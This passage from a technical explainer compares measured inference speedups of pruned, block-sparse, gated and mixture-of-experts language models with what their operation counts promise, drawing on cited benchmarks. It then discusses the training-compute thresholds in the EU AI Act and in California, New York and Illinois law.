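Up to 70% sparsity, the speedup closely follows the reduction in bytes. At 20%, the positions take up as much space as the removed weights did, and the model runs no faster despite having a fifth fewer useful MACs. To recover the column numbers, the kernel has each of 32 threads add up eight distances, then combines the sums in five steps. This extra work adds little time, because the general-purpose cores would otherwise be waiting for memory.

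The test favours sparse weights because, with one user and no prompt, the weights make up nearly all the memory traffic. The KV cache, which pruning doesn't shrink, is tiny. The 70% and 90% rows show only what the kernel can do, since Wanda pruning at those levels ruins the model.

The gain is harder to obtain on data-centre chips. Lu and colleagues compared sparse kernels with cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of dense kernels, on an H100. None beat cuBLAS with half of the weights removed and 32 tokens in the batch. Flash-LLM's position data made its matrices almost as large as dense ones. SpInfer, a 2025 system, uses a compact bitmask, but the H100's general-purpose cores could not unpack it as fast as memory delivered it. By Macko and Boža's figures, the general-purpose cores of an RTX 4090 can perform about 80 operations in the time one byte arrives from memory. The H100's can perform only about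 20, based on Nvidia's specifications, so they can do much less unpacking while they wait for data.

Lu and colleagues reduced the unpacking by fitting most of the weights into a pattern that tensor cores accept directly, with two weights in each group of four. When half of the weights are missing at random, a quarter of the groups have three left and one in sixteen has all four, so about 19% of the remaining weights don't fit the pattern. The program moves nearly all of these into empty places in other groups, and the general-purpose cores only have to unpack the moves. With batches of 16 and 32, this was the first unstructured kernel to beat dense multiplication on a chip with such fast memory. At those batch sizes, it ran up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer.

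In prefill, however, the same kernel, Flash-LLM and SpInfer are all slower than cuBLAS. Prefill is compute-bound, so the unpacking only adds time. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend their kernel for services that run prefill and decode on separate machines.

### Two weights in every four

Nvidia's chips since the Ampere generation of 2020 can skip zeros in hardware if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. In each group of four consecutive weights along a row, at most two may be non-zero. The format stores two values per group, each with a 2-bit index giving its position. The tensor core uses the index to select the matching input, so it covers twice as many terms of the sum in each cycle. Every group has the same number of values, so the work is balanced, and the inputs are always close together. The hardware limit is a twofold speedup, which matches the halving of the MAC count. Memory traffic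 for 16-bit weights falls less, to 9/16 of the dense amount.

Measured speedups are lower. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) timed the weight multiplications of Llama-3.1-8B on three chips. With 16-bit numbers and batches of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the median speedup was 1.63 on the L40S, 1.44 on the H100 and 1.43 on the RTX PRO 6000. With batches of 16 and 128 tokens, as in decoding, the medians were 1.72 on the L40S, 0.77 on the H100 and 1.63 on the RTX PRO 6000. The H100's sparse kernel was thus typically slower than the dense one at these small batch sizes, although it had 44% fewer bytes of weights to read, so it must have used the memory bandwidth much less efficiently. On Nvidia's newer B200, *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) likewise found the sparse kernel sometimes slower than the dense one for small batches and up to twice as fast for large ones.

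Qin also ran whole models on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The sparse model was Sparse-Llama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had pruned to the two-in-four pattern and retrained.

| Model | Weights in memory | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode, 1 user | Decode, 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 GiB | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 |
| Two-in-four, 16-bit | 9.3 GiB | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 |
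| Dense, 8-bit | 8.5 GiB | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 |
| Two-in-four, 8-bit | 6.1 GiB | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 |

With 16-bit numbers, halving the useful MACs in the weight multiplications did not speed up prefill and made decoding for one user 15% slower. Qin attributes the prefill result to vLLM's sparse software, which performed much worse than Nvidia's sparse library on the same chip. With 8-bit numbers, the sparse model was 27% faster in prefill and 18% faster in decoding for one user. The speedup disappeared when Qin ran the same sparse weights through dense kernels.

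The dense 8-bit model performs twice as many weight multiplications as the sparse 16-bit one, yet it was 45% faster in prefill. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the bytes per number and doubles the tensor cores' peak rate. In Qin's kernel timings, dense 8-bit multiplication was faster than sparse 16-bit multiplication on all three chips.

The pattern also damages the model more than choosing the zeros freely does. Without retraining, the sparse 8-bit model solved 3% of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 55% for the dense 8-bit model. Sparse-Llama recovered fully, but only after retraining on 13 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues avoid retraining by applying the pattern to only half of the weights in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that holds most of its weights. This removes a quarter of the MACs there, so the speedup can be at most 1.33-fold.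 On B200 chips with 8-bit numbers, decoding was up to 1.2 times as fast, and Qwen3-32B's average score on four tests fell only from 71.7 to 70.8. When the pattern was applied to all of the feed-forward weights, the score fell to 60.3.

In early 2026 the maintainers of vLLM removed support for the pattern because few users relied on it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a different pattern for 4-bit numbers, which keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in each group of eight. Qin measured multiplication with this new pattern as 1.4 times as fast as dense 4-bit multiplication on those chips, but converting Sparse-Llama to the new pattern discarded a third of its remaining weights and made the model unusable.

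### Whole blocks

Block sparsity divides a matrix into square blocks and keeps or removes each one whole. A 64-by-64 block contains 4,096 weights, so storing one position per block takes almost no extra space. Each kept block is dense, so tensor cores can multiply it in the ordinary way. A kernel can skip both the loading and the arithmetic for a removed block.

In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models that were sparse from the start, which lets them adapt to far more zeros than models pruned after training. They also measured the inference speed of a block-sparse LLaMA model with a billion parameters. With blocks of size 64, it ran about 1.3 times as fast as the dense model at 70% sparsity and about 1.6 times as fast at 95%, even though the MAC counts of the sparse layers fell by factors of 3.3 and 20.

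Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to current kernels and hardware support. Work outside the sparse layers could also explain much of it, because the model keeps its input table and output layer dense, and sparse weights don't affect attention between tokens. If the sparse layers took 40% of the dense model's running time and everything else stayed the same, perfect skipping would give speedups of 1.39 and 1.61, close to the measured values. Xiao and colleagues don't report how running time divides between the sparse layers and the rest of the model, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

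Larger blocks allow less precise choices about which weights to keep. At 90% sparsity, training with a block size of 32 raised perplexity by about one point compared with choosing weights individually.

### Smaller dense matrices

Removing whole rows or columns leaves a smaller matrix with no gaps. It needs no position data and runs on ordinary dense kernels, so the hardware doesn't perform the MACs that the count leaves out. *Beyond FLOPs* compares this approach with several others on the same hardware and software.

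Hu and colleagues classify pruning methods by which dimension of a matrix multiplication they reduce. In the m × k × n formula for counting MACs, m is the number of tokens, k the number of inputs to a layer and n the number of outputs. They treat removing a whole layer as reducing m to zero in that layer, because its multiplications are skipped for every token. Removing an output reduces n in that layer and k in the next multiplication, which has one fewer input. Two-in-four pruning reduces only k, as does low-rank pruning, which replaces one matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The classification also covers methods that choose what to skip separately for each input.

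The speed tests used Llama-3.1-8B with 16-bit numbers on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip, at various batch sizes and context lengths. The software used CUDA Graphs, so launch overhead was small. The table shows average speedups over the dense model. The last column gives the relative loss in average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning at 50% sparsity.

| What the method removes | Prefill, 25% | Decode, 25% | Prefill, 50% | Decode, 50% | Accuracy loss, 50% |
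|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 1.29× | 1.32× | 1.88× | 1.91× | 30% |
| Rows and columns within layers | 1.27× | 1.27× | 1.77× | 1.70× | 26% |
| Rows and columns across all layers | 1.13× | 1.08× | 1.59× | 1.46× | 38% |
| Rank | 1.15× | 1.09× | 1.43× | 1.46× | 20% |
| Two weights in every four | – | – | 1.08× | 1.14× | 11% |

If running time fell in proportion to sparsity, the speedup would be 1.33 at 25% sparsity and 2 at 50%. Removing layers comes close because it also removes their attention, their part of the KV cache and their kernel launches. The methods in the lower rows add work. Cutting matrix rows and columns across all layers requires an extra multiplication to keep the layers compatible, and low-rank pruning replaces each multiplication with two. In one decoding setting, the low-rank model with 25% sparsity ran 3% slower than the dense one.

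The gain from the two-in-four pattern is small mainly because of work outside the multiplication itself. For batches of 4,096 tokens or more, Hu and colleagues' sparse kernel was about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the dense one, in line with Qin's 1.43 on the same type of chip. But Nvidia's hardware accepts the sparse matrix only as the first of the two factors, so the program has to rearrange the multiplication and transpose the result. The time spent outside the main multiplications rose by 41% in prefill and by 287% in decode.

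For small batches, the sparse kernel's speed depended heavily on the shape of the matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has one matrix that turns 4,096 inputs into 14,336 outputs and another that turns 14,336 inputs into 4,096 outputs. Both have the same number of weights and need the same number of MACs. With 32 tokens, the sparse kernel was 56% faster than the dense one on the first matrix, but on the second it took 2.7 times as long as the dense one. The second matrix has fewer outputs, which probably gives the sparse kernel too few separate pieces of work to keep the whole chip busy.

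Removing rows or columns can also affect speed unevenly. The next table shows how much faster one of the model's attention matrices (4,096 by 4,096) ran when Hu and colleagues removed part of it.

| Share removed | Promised by the MAC count | 4,096 tokens, fewer outputs | 4,096 tokens, fewer inputs | 1 token, fewer outputs | 1 token, fewer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 1.00× | 1.10× | 1.01× | 0.96× |
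| 30% | 1.43× | 1.01× | 1.36× | 1.39× | 1.20× |
| 50% | 2.00× | 1.48× | 1.85× | 1.65× | 1.72× |
| 60% | 2.50× | 1.48× | 2.21× | 1.64× | 1.65× |
| 70% | 3.33× | 2.45× | 2.75× | 1.94× | 1.86× |

With 4,096 tokens, removing 30% of the outputs saved almost no time. The chip divides the output into tiles and processes them in waves, one tile per processing unit, so removing outputs saves time only when it eliminates a whole wave. Removing inputs shortens the sum within every tile, so the time falls more smoothly. The wider matrix, with 14,336 outputs, fills many waves, and removing half of its outputs made the multiplication 1.98 times as fast.

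With one token, removing 10% of the inputs made the multiplication slower than the dense version, both on this matrix and on the one with 14,336 outputs. On the matrix with 14,336 inputs, the speedup fell from 2.31 with 30% of the outputs removed to 1.66 with 40% removed. Removing 30% of the work can't by itself produce a speedup of 2.31. The software may have switched to a better kernel, or more of the smaller matrix may have stayed in the chip's cache.

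All of these tests used widths that were multiples of 16, because kernels load several numbers at a time from evenly spaced addresses. Hu and colleagues tested an odd width by removing one input from a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs. This cut the throughput to a third with 16-bit numbers and to an eighth with 8-bit numbers. For a whole model at 50% sparsity, odd widths reduced the prefill speed by up to 35%.

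At 50% sparsity, the two-in-four pattern preserved accuracy best of the five kinds of pruning whose average speedups are given above, but it gave the smallest speedup. Removing whole layers gave the largest speedup but reduced accuracy by almost a third. The accuracy gap partly reflects training, because the two-in-four result comes from a version whose developers had used long training to choose which weights to set to zero, while the other methods had a short round of fine-tuning. Removing fewer layers can be a better trade-off. With an eighth of its layers removed, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy and ran 1.12 times as fast, close to the 1.14 times that a proportional saving would give.

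## The cost of gating and expert routing

Some models select which parts of the network to run for each input, a step called gating, whereas a pruned model leaves out the same weights every time. Models with gating can store a very large number of weights but use only a few at a time, so their operation counts are low for their size. But the chip has to compute the selection before it can skip anything, and then reorganise the remaining work. Both steps take time, and an operation count includes little or none of it.

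### A gated network with fewer MACs and a longer running time

Choi (2025), in *DynamicGate-MLP*, adds gates to a small network of fully connected layers, where each unit computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. A second, smaller network reads the same inputs and gives each unit a score, z. The model turns the score into a probability p and opens the unit's gate if p is above a threshold θ:

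p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ τ)), and the gate is 1 if p > θ and 0 otherwise

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how steeply p rises with the score. The layer multiplies each unit's output by its gate, so a closed gate makes the output zero.

Training for accuracy alone gives the model little reason to close any gates. Choi therefore adds a penalty on gate use, so that training minimises

task loss + λ × (the average p in each layer, added up over the layers)

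A higher λ closes more gates. If λ rises too quickly, nearly all of them can close early in training and accuracy collapses, so Choi starts λ at zero and raises it gradually.

To express the saving, Choi weights the share of open gates in each layer by the layer's size:

relative MACs = sum of (share of gates open × inputs × units) ÷ sum of (inputs × units)

Suppose one layer has 1,000 inputs and 500 units, and the next has 500 inputs and 100 units. If 40% of the gates are open in the first layer and 80% in the second, the relative figure is (0.4 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 50,000) ÷ 550,000, or 0.44. The formula leaves out the network that computes the scores. If each layer's scores came from a full matrix, with one weight for each pair of input and unit, computing them would take as many MACs as the ungated layers, and the true figure would be 1.44. Gating saves arithmetic only if computing the scores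 takes far fewer MACs than the layers being gated.

Choi timed several versions of a network that identifies blood cell types from gene activity. The table gives averages over three runs. RigL is a training method that keeps the number of connections fixed but repeatedly replaces the weakest ones.

| Version | MACs (millions) | Time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.51 | 7.20 | 91.8% |
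| Fixed pruning | 1.25 | 3.31 | 92.2% |
| Gates | 0.99 | 8.32 | 92.6% |
| RigL | 0.63 | 9.61 | 93.3% |
| Gates and RigL | 0.54 | 11.24 | 92.4% |

Gating removed 61% of the MACs but made the network take 16% longer, while pruning removed only half of the MACs and more than halved the time. Choi does not say whether the times are for training or for running the trained network. The network is tiny, so fixed overheads probably account for much of the time, and a large language model might not slow down by the same amount.

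Choi gives several reasons why gating can lower the MAC count without lowering latency. Ordinary kernels still process zeros, and in small networks memory traffic and kernel launches can take longer than the arithmetic. Both of these reasons also apply to pruned weights. With gating, the chip also has to compute the gates, compare them with the threshold and apply them. Each input in a batch can have a different pattern of open gates, which makes the kernels less efficient.

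### Turning closed gates into saved time

The chip can't start the work that a gate controls until it has computed the gate, so the two have to run one after the other. Computing the gate often also takes extra kernels, each of which has to be launched separately.

Comparing the gates with the threshold produces a mask of ones and zeros, where each one marks an open gate. A kernel that skips the zeros usually needs a list of the positions of the ones instead. To build this list in parallel, the threads have to exchange counts, because where each thread writes in the list depends on how many open gates come before its own.

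Software can avoid the list by having each thread check the mask and skip its work if the gate is closed. But Nvidia chips run threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. If one thread has work, the other 31 wait for it. If half of the gates are open at random, a whole group can skip its work only about once in four billion cases.

If the model drops whole tokens, software has to gather the remaining ones into a continuous block and later scatter the results back to the right places. These steps move data without doing any arithmetic. *MoEMB* (Cui, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with and without them. The model converts text, images and video into lists of numbers that a search system can compare, and one version drops the less important visual tokens partway through. When the software only masked the dropped tokens, the model handled about 44 queries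 per second whether it kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the visual tokens. When the software packed the remaining tokens together, throughput rose from 45.7 queries per second with all the tokens to 54.9 with a quarter of the visual ones. Removing 30% of the FLOP therefore raised throughput by 20%, compared with the 42% gain if time had fallen in proportion.

In an example that combines these overheads, one part of a model accounts for 60% of both its MACs and its running time. Gating halves the MACs in that part, but the kernel that skips operations is 80% as efficient as the dense one, and the gate takes 5% of the original running time.

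| | Original time | Time with gating |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | 40 | 40 |
| Gated part | 60 | 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 |
| Gate | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 82.5 |

MACs fall by 30%, which would give a speedup of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) if running time fell in proportion, but the actual speedup is 1.21 (100 ÷ 82.5). If the kernel were only 55% as efficient as the dense one, gating would save almost no time. If the kernel could not skip anything, the model would be 5% slower than without gating.

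### Skipping units inside a layer

Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If an activation is zero or close to zero, the weights that multiply it contribute little to the result, and software can skip them for that token. This is called activation sparsity. When a model decodes for one user, skipping weights can save memory traffic as well as arithmetic, because the chip doesn't have to load them.

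WiSparse, the method that made Llama-3.1-8B 17% faster with 46% fewer operations, has a very cheap gate. Chen and colleagues score each activation as

|activation| × (size of its column of weights)^α

and keep it if the score is above a threshold. A small activation can therefore survive if its weights are large. The software works out the column sizes in advance and sets α and the threshold for each layer using sample text, so the gate needs little more than one multiplication and one comparison per activation. The gains were slightly larger on two other models, at about 21% for both Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's average score on six tests fell from 65.6 to 63.6.

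The gate adds little overhead, so most of the lost speedup probably has other causes. At 153.5 tokens per second, the dense Llama model took 6.5 ms per token. The H20's memory delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, so reading the model's 15 GB of weights would take about 3.75 ms at full bandwidth. Cutting that time by 46% would save 1.7 ms and make the model 1.36 times as fast, compared with the 1.86 times that the operation count implies. The measured saving was about 1 ms. By this estimate, most of the gap between the implied and measured speedups comes from time that the model doesn't spend reading weights, and the rest comes from the sparse kernels and the masks.

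#### A cheaper gate

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, retrain language models so that far more activations are exactly zero. They work on the feed-forward block, which in most current models has three matrices of equal size. The block applies a simple function to the first matrix's output and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the second matrix's output. The third matrix turns this product into the block's output. The first matrix already acts as a kind of gate, because the chip can skip a row of the second matrix and a column of the third for each zero the function produces.

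In most models, the activation function rarely produces exact zeros. Model casting replaces it partway through training with one that outputs zero for negative inputs and matches the old function for positive inputs. The training program then penalizes large activations, automatically adjusting the penalty to move the model towards a chosen sparsity. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, this method reached 89% sparsity and raised the loss by 0.7%.

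The chip still has to multiply by the whole first matrix to locate the zeros. If each matrix takes one unit of work and the sparsity is s, the block's total work falls from 3 units to 1 + 2 × (1 − s). At 90% sparsity this is 1.2 units, so the FLOP fall by a factor of 2.5. Even if every entry were zero, the factor would only be 3.

Low-parameter gating reduces the arithmetic for the first matrix by replacing it with the product of two thin matrices, plus a fixed matrix that has a single 1 in each row and takes almost no computation to apply. The design also widens the block to keep the number of parameters the same. The gate's share of the block's arithmetic drops from 33% to about 7%, and at 90% sparsity the FLOP fall by a factor of 6.0. A developer gets the full benefit only by training the model with this design from the start.

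Lomeli and colleagues wrote kernels for both designs and timed them on a 5.8-billion-parameter model processing one token at a time. The table shows the speedups at 90% sparsity.

| | FLOP reduction in the block | Block on a GPU, 32-bit | Block on a GPU, 16-bit | Whole model on a CPU, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gate | 2.5× | 2.06× | 1.71× | 1.53× |
| Low-parameter gate | 6.0× | 3.31× | 2.41× | 1.88× |

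The standard gate achieves most of the expected speedup with 32-bit numbers, but both designs gain less with 16-bit numbers, which language models use more often. The gains probably shrink because 16-bit weights load in half the time, while launching kernels and handling positions take as long as before. The GPU figures also exclude attention and everything else outside the feed-forward blocks. If these blocks took 60% of a model's running time, making them 2.41 times as fast would make the whole model 1.54 times as fast.

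The gains also depend on processing one token at a time. In a batch, each token has its own pattern of zeros, and the chip has to load every row and column that at least one token needs. If each token uses a random 10% of the units, a batch of 8 uses 57% of them and a batch of 32 uses 97%. Chen and colleagues list the differences in patterns between tokens as a limitation of WiSparse.

#### Building the list inside the multiplication

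In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (2026) tried to use activation sparsity to speed up models on large batches, where dense kernels are most efficient. With a mild penalty on activations during training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in each feed-forward block for an average token, and its accuracy on seven tests barely changed.

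Building the list of nonzero activations is one of the main obstacles. A separate group of threads computes each tile of a matrix multiplication, so no single group has a whole row. ELLPACK, an established sparse format, packs all the nonzero values of a row together at the start of the row. To use it, the groups would have to wait for one another, or the software would have to launch another kernel to read the finished result from memory and pack it.

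Cetin and colleagues designed a format called TwELL, which packs the nonzero values within each tile separately, so the kernel that computes a tile can pack it before writing it to memory. In one version, each row of a tile shrinks from 256 entries to 32 slots, one for the number of nonzero values and 31 for the values and their positions. A second kernel handles the second and third matrices in a single launch. For each nonzero value in a token's list, it reads only the matching column of the second matrix and the matching row of the third.

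On H100 chips, the sparse models processed text 17% faster than dense ones at 0.5 billion parameters and 20.5% faster at 2 billion. Training was 1.5% slower at 0.5 billion parameters and 21.9% faster at 2 billion. The largest sparse model trained with more text per chip at a time than its dense counterpart, so part of its training speedup may come from the larger batch.

The TwELL kernels achieved these gains in a setting where dense kernels beat the sparse-weight kernels that Lu and colleagues tested. But the TwELL kernels had over 99% zeros to skip, compared with about half for the pruned weights, and the speedup was still much smaller than the reduction in multiplications would suggest. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, skipping nearly all of the second and third matrices removes about 45% of the multiplications by weights in each layer. If time fell in proportion, the speedup would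 be about 1.8, but the measured speedup was 1.19. Part of the gap probably arises because the few multiplications left in the second and third matrices run on the chip's general-purpose cores, which are much slower than its tensor cores. Attention between tokens also takes as long as before.

In many layers, the busiest token used over ten times as many units as the average token. This barely affected the speed of the trained models, because the chip works on many tokens at once and can continue with others while a busy one finishes. It was more of a problem in training, where the program has to reserve memory for the activations. Cetin and colleagues therefore store the activations of the few busiest tokens in an ordinary dense matrix and the rest in a compact sparse one.

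### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The main model in *MoEMB*, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them. The router takes only about 0.5 million MACs per token in each layer, compared with 25 million for the eight experts.

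Memory traffic is the larger source of delay. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, a batch has 64 tokens, and each token goes to eight experts, with every expert equally likely. Each token uses a sixteenth of the expert weights, so the probability that it doesn't use a particular expert is 15/16. The probability that none of the 64 tokens uses that expert is (15/16)⁶⁴, or 1.6%. On average, the batch uses about 126 of the 128 experts, so the processor has to read about 98% of the expert weights from memory.

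| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts used | Expert arithmetic (one token = 1) | Expert weights loaded (one token = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 23% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 64% | 16 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 98% | 64 | 15.7 |
| 256 | 100% | 256 | 16 |

When the chip decodes for 64 users, it loads nearly all the expert weights at every step, much as it would for a dense model of the same total size. A dense model with the same number of operations per token would have only a sixteenth as many weights in place of the experts. The minimum time for loading the expert weights is therefore almost 16 times as long as for their dense counterparts.

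Larger batches raise arithmetic intensity, but with 64 tokens, each expert still processes only four on average, which gives about 4 FLOP per byte with 16-bit weights. Reaching the H100's ridge point of 295 FLOP per byte would take a batch of about 4,700 tokens. Real routers also don't choose experts uniformly. Cui and colleagues found that the choice depends strongly on whether the input is a photo, a document, a video or text, so a batch of similar inputs may use fewer experts than the table suggests.

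#### Partly filled tiles

In large batches, the experts' arithmetic matters more, and a model can reduce it by sending some tokens to fewer experts. Cui and colleagues tested whether this saves time. Grouped matrix multiplication, a common kernel for mixture-of-experts models, runs all the experts in one launch. It processes each expert's tokens in tiles of up to 128, and a partly filled tile takes almost as long as a full one.

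With 4,096 tokens in the batch, each of the 256 experts receives an average of 8 × 4,096 ÷ 256 = 128 tokens, which fills one tile. Skipping 52.9% of the expert calls leaves about 60 tokens per expert, which still need one tile. The model ran at 0.91 times its original speed because it also had to compute the gates that decided what to skip. With 8,192 tokens, each expert receives about 256, which fills two tiles. Skipping 69.6% of the calls leaves about 78 tokens per expert, which fit in one tile, and the model ran at 1.11 times its original speed.

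This explanation depends on every expert receiving the same number of tokens. In practice, some experts would receive more than 128 tokens in the smaller batch and need a second tile, so skipping should have removed at least a few tiles. The model slowed down anyway, so the gates must have taken more time than the skipping saved.

Cui and colleagues also compared three ways of running the experts on an H200. The simplest runs them one after another, another uses the grouped kernel, and the third uses SonicMoE, a newer kernel that handles tiles and memory traffic more efficiently. The table shows queries per second for each.

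| Average experts per token | FLOP removed | One expert at a time | Grouped kernel | SonicMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0% | 6.7 | 38.1 | 53.6 |
| 4.0 | 20% | 9.9 | 41.4 | 60.5 |
| 2.4 | 28% | 12.7 | 43.0 | 63.7 |
| 1.1 | 34% | 16.8 | 44.3 | 66.4 |

Skipping six-sevenths of the expert calls removed 34% of the FLOP, which would make the model 1.52 times as fast if time fell in proportion. It made the model only 1.16 times as fast with the grouped kernel and 1.24 times as fast with SonicMoE. Switching from the grouped kernel to SonicMoE without skipping any calls made the model 1.41 times as fast, a larger gain than skipping gave with either kernel.

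Skipping experts gave the largest speedup, a factor of 2.5, when the experts were run one at a time, but only because that method was so slow to begin with. Even with 34% of the FLOP removed, it handled fewer than half as many queries as the grouped kernel did with no skipping. Cui and colleagues note that some earlier work on skipping experts used this slow method, which makes the reported speedups larger than they would be with a good kernel.

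The gain also depends on what the model skips. The next table compares four methods from *MoEMB*. The score is the average over 78 search and classification tasks, and the full model scores 70.3.

| What the model skips | FLOP removed | Speedup if proportional | Measured speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the expert calls | 12% | 1.14× | 1.06× | 69.4 |
| 70% of visual tokens | 32% | 1.47× | 1.27× | 69.3 |
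| 14% of layers | 7.7% | 1.08× | 1.17× | 69.5 |
| The last 4 of 40 layers | 5.4% | 1.06× | 1.12× | 68.7 |

Skipping layers saved more time than the operation count implies, while skipping tokens or expert calls saved less. Skipping a layer probably saves more because it removes the layer's kernel launches and memory traffic as well as its arithmetic, and the remaining layers still run on full tiles.

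#### Uneven load and communication

Large mixture-of-experts models often have too many weights for one chip, so developers spread the experts across several. Each layer takes as long as its busiest chip, and the others have to wait. If eight chips share the experts equally and one of them receives 20% of the work instead of 12.5%, the layer takes 1.6 times as long as it would with an even split, even though the number of MACs is the same.

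Developers can train the router to spread tokens more evenly, but this may conflict with sending each token to the experts that suit it best. When Cui and colleagues added a load-balancing penalty and a second penalty that keeps the router's scores small, their model's average score fell from 69.5 to 66.6. They were adapting a router that had already learned its assignments, so a model trained with such penalties from the start might lose less.

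Tokens also have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to come back. In the main *MoEMB* model, a token is a list of 2,048 numbers, or about 4 KB in 16-bit format. Sending it separately to eight experts on other chips and returning eight results moves about 66 KB per layer. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in a server, carries about 450 billion bytes per second in each direction on an H200, so the transfers take about 0.15 microseconds per token. The eight experts need about 50 million FLOP, which takes 0.05 microseconds at the chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

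If the links and the chips both ran at full speed, communication would thus take about three times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Software can reduce the delay by doing other work during the transfers, or by sending a token only once to a chip that holds several of its experts. Connections between servers are usually slower than NVLink, so the delay is longer for models spread over many servers. Cui and colleagues ran their kernel comparison on a single H200, so their speedups don't include any of this communication time.

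## What training-compute laws count and why

Current laws on advanced AI in the European Union and three US states put extra duties on developers whose training runs pass a set number of operations. Memory traffic, launch overhead and communication between chips change how long a model takes to run, but not how many operations its training took. California's definition, as the California Department of Technology gives it, covers "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't mention the type of chip or how long the run took.

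### The thresholds as of December 2026

| Rule | Training operations | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | The model generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ (presumption) | The developer can rebut the presumption | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
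| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, summarise risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

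The 10²³ FLOP figure comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, not from the Act itself, and it is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the Commission's figure.

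The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers heavier duties (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The Commission can also amend the figure as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The legal category therefore depends on capability, and the operation count determines who bears the burden of proof.

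California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Attorney General enforces the act's civil penalties.

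New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and that Illinois adopted the same threshold. The trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

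A model can exceed one of these thresholds but not another. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half the threshold in the three states.

The 10²⁶ figure is older than any of the state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it first, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, which the Center for Data Innovation names as the first model to exceed the threshold.

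### The argument from speed

Someone who has seen how badly operation counts predict running time might argue as follows:

1. These laws select models by the number of operations in their training.
2. A number of operations does not predict how long a computer takes to perform them.
3. So the laws select the wrong models.

The description of the laws is correct. The claim about time is also correct, although it holds less strongly for training, which uses large batches, than for decoding. Utilisation still varies between training runs, so two runs with the same operation count can easily differ in duration by a factor of two.

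The conclusion would follow only if the threshold existed to find fast models or long training runs. California's statute doesn't state that purpose, and neither do Heim and Koessler, who distinguish the total number of operations from the number a computer performs per second.

Suppose two laboratories train the same model on the same data with 10²⁶ FLOP, each on 20,000 H100 chips. One sustains 40% of peak performance and finishes in 146 days. The other has worse software, sustains 20% and needs 293 days. The models have the same abilities and pose the same risks. A threshold on operations would cover both or neither, but a threshold of 200 days of training would cover only the laboratory with the worse software.

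A threshold on the speed of the finished model would work no better. Small models decode faster than large ones, so a law covering fast models would apply to the least capable ones first. If the law covered slow models instead, developers could easily escape it by buying chips with faster memory. The kernels and pruning methods that change a model's speed by 20% or 50% mostly leave its abilities unchanged or slightly reduced.

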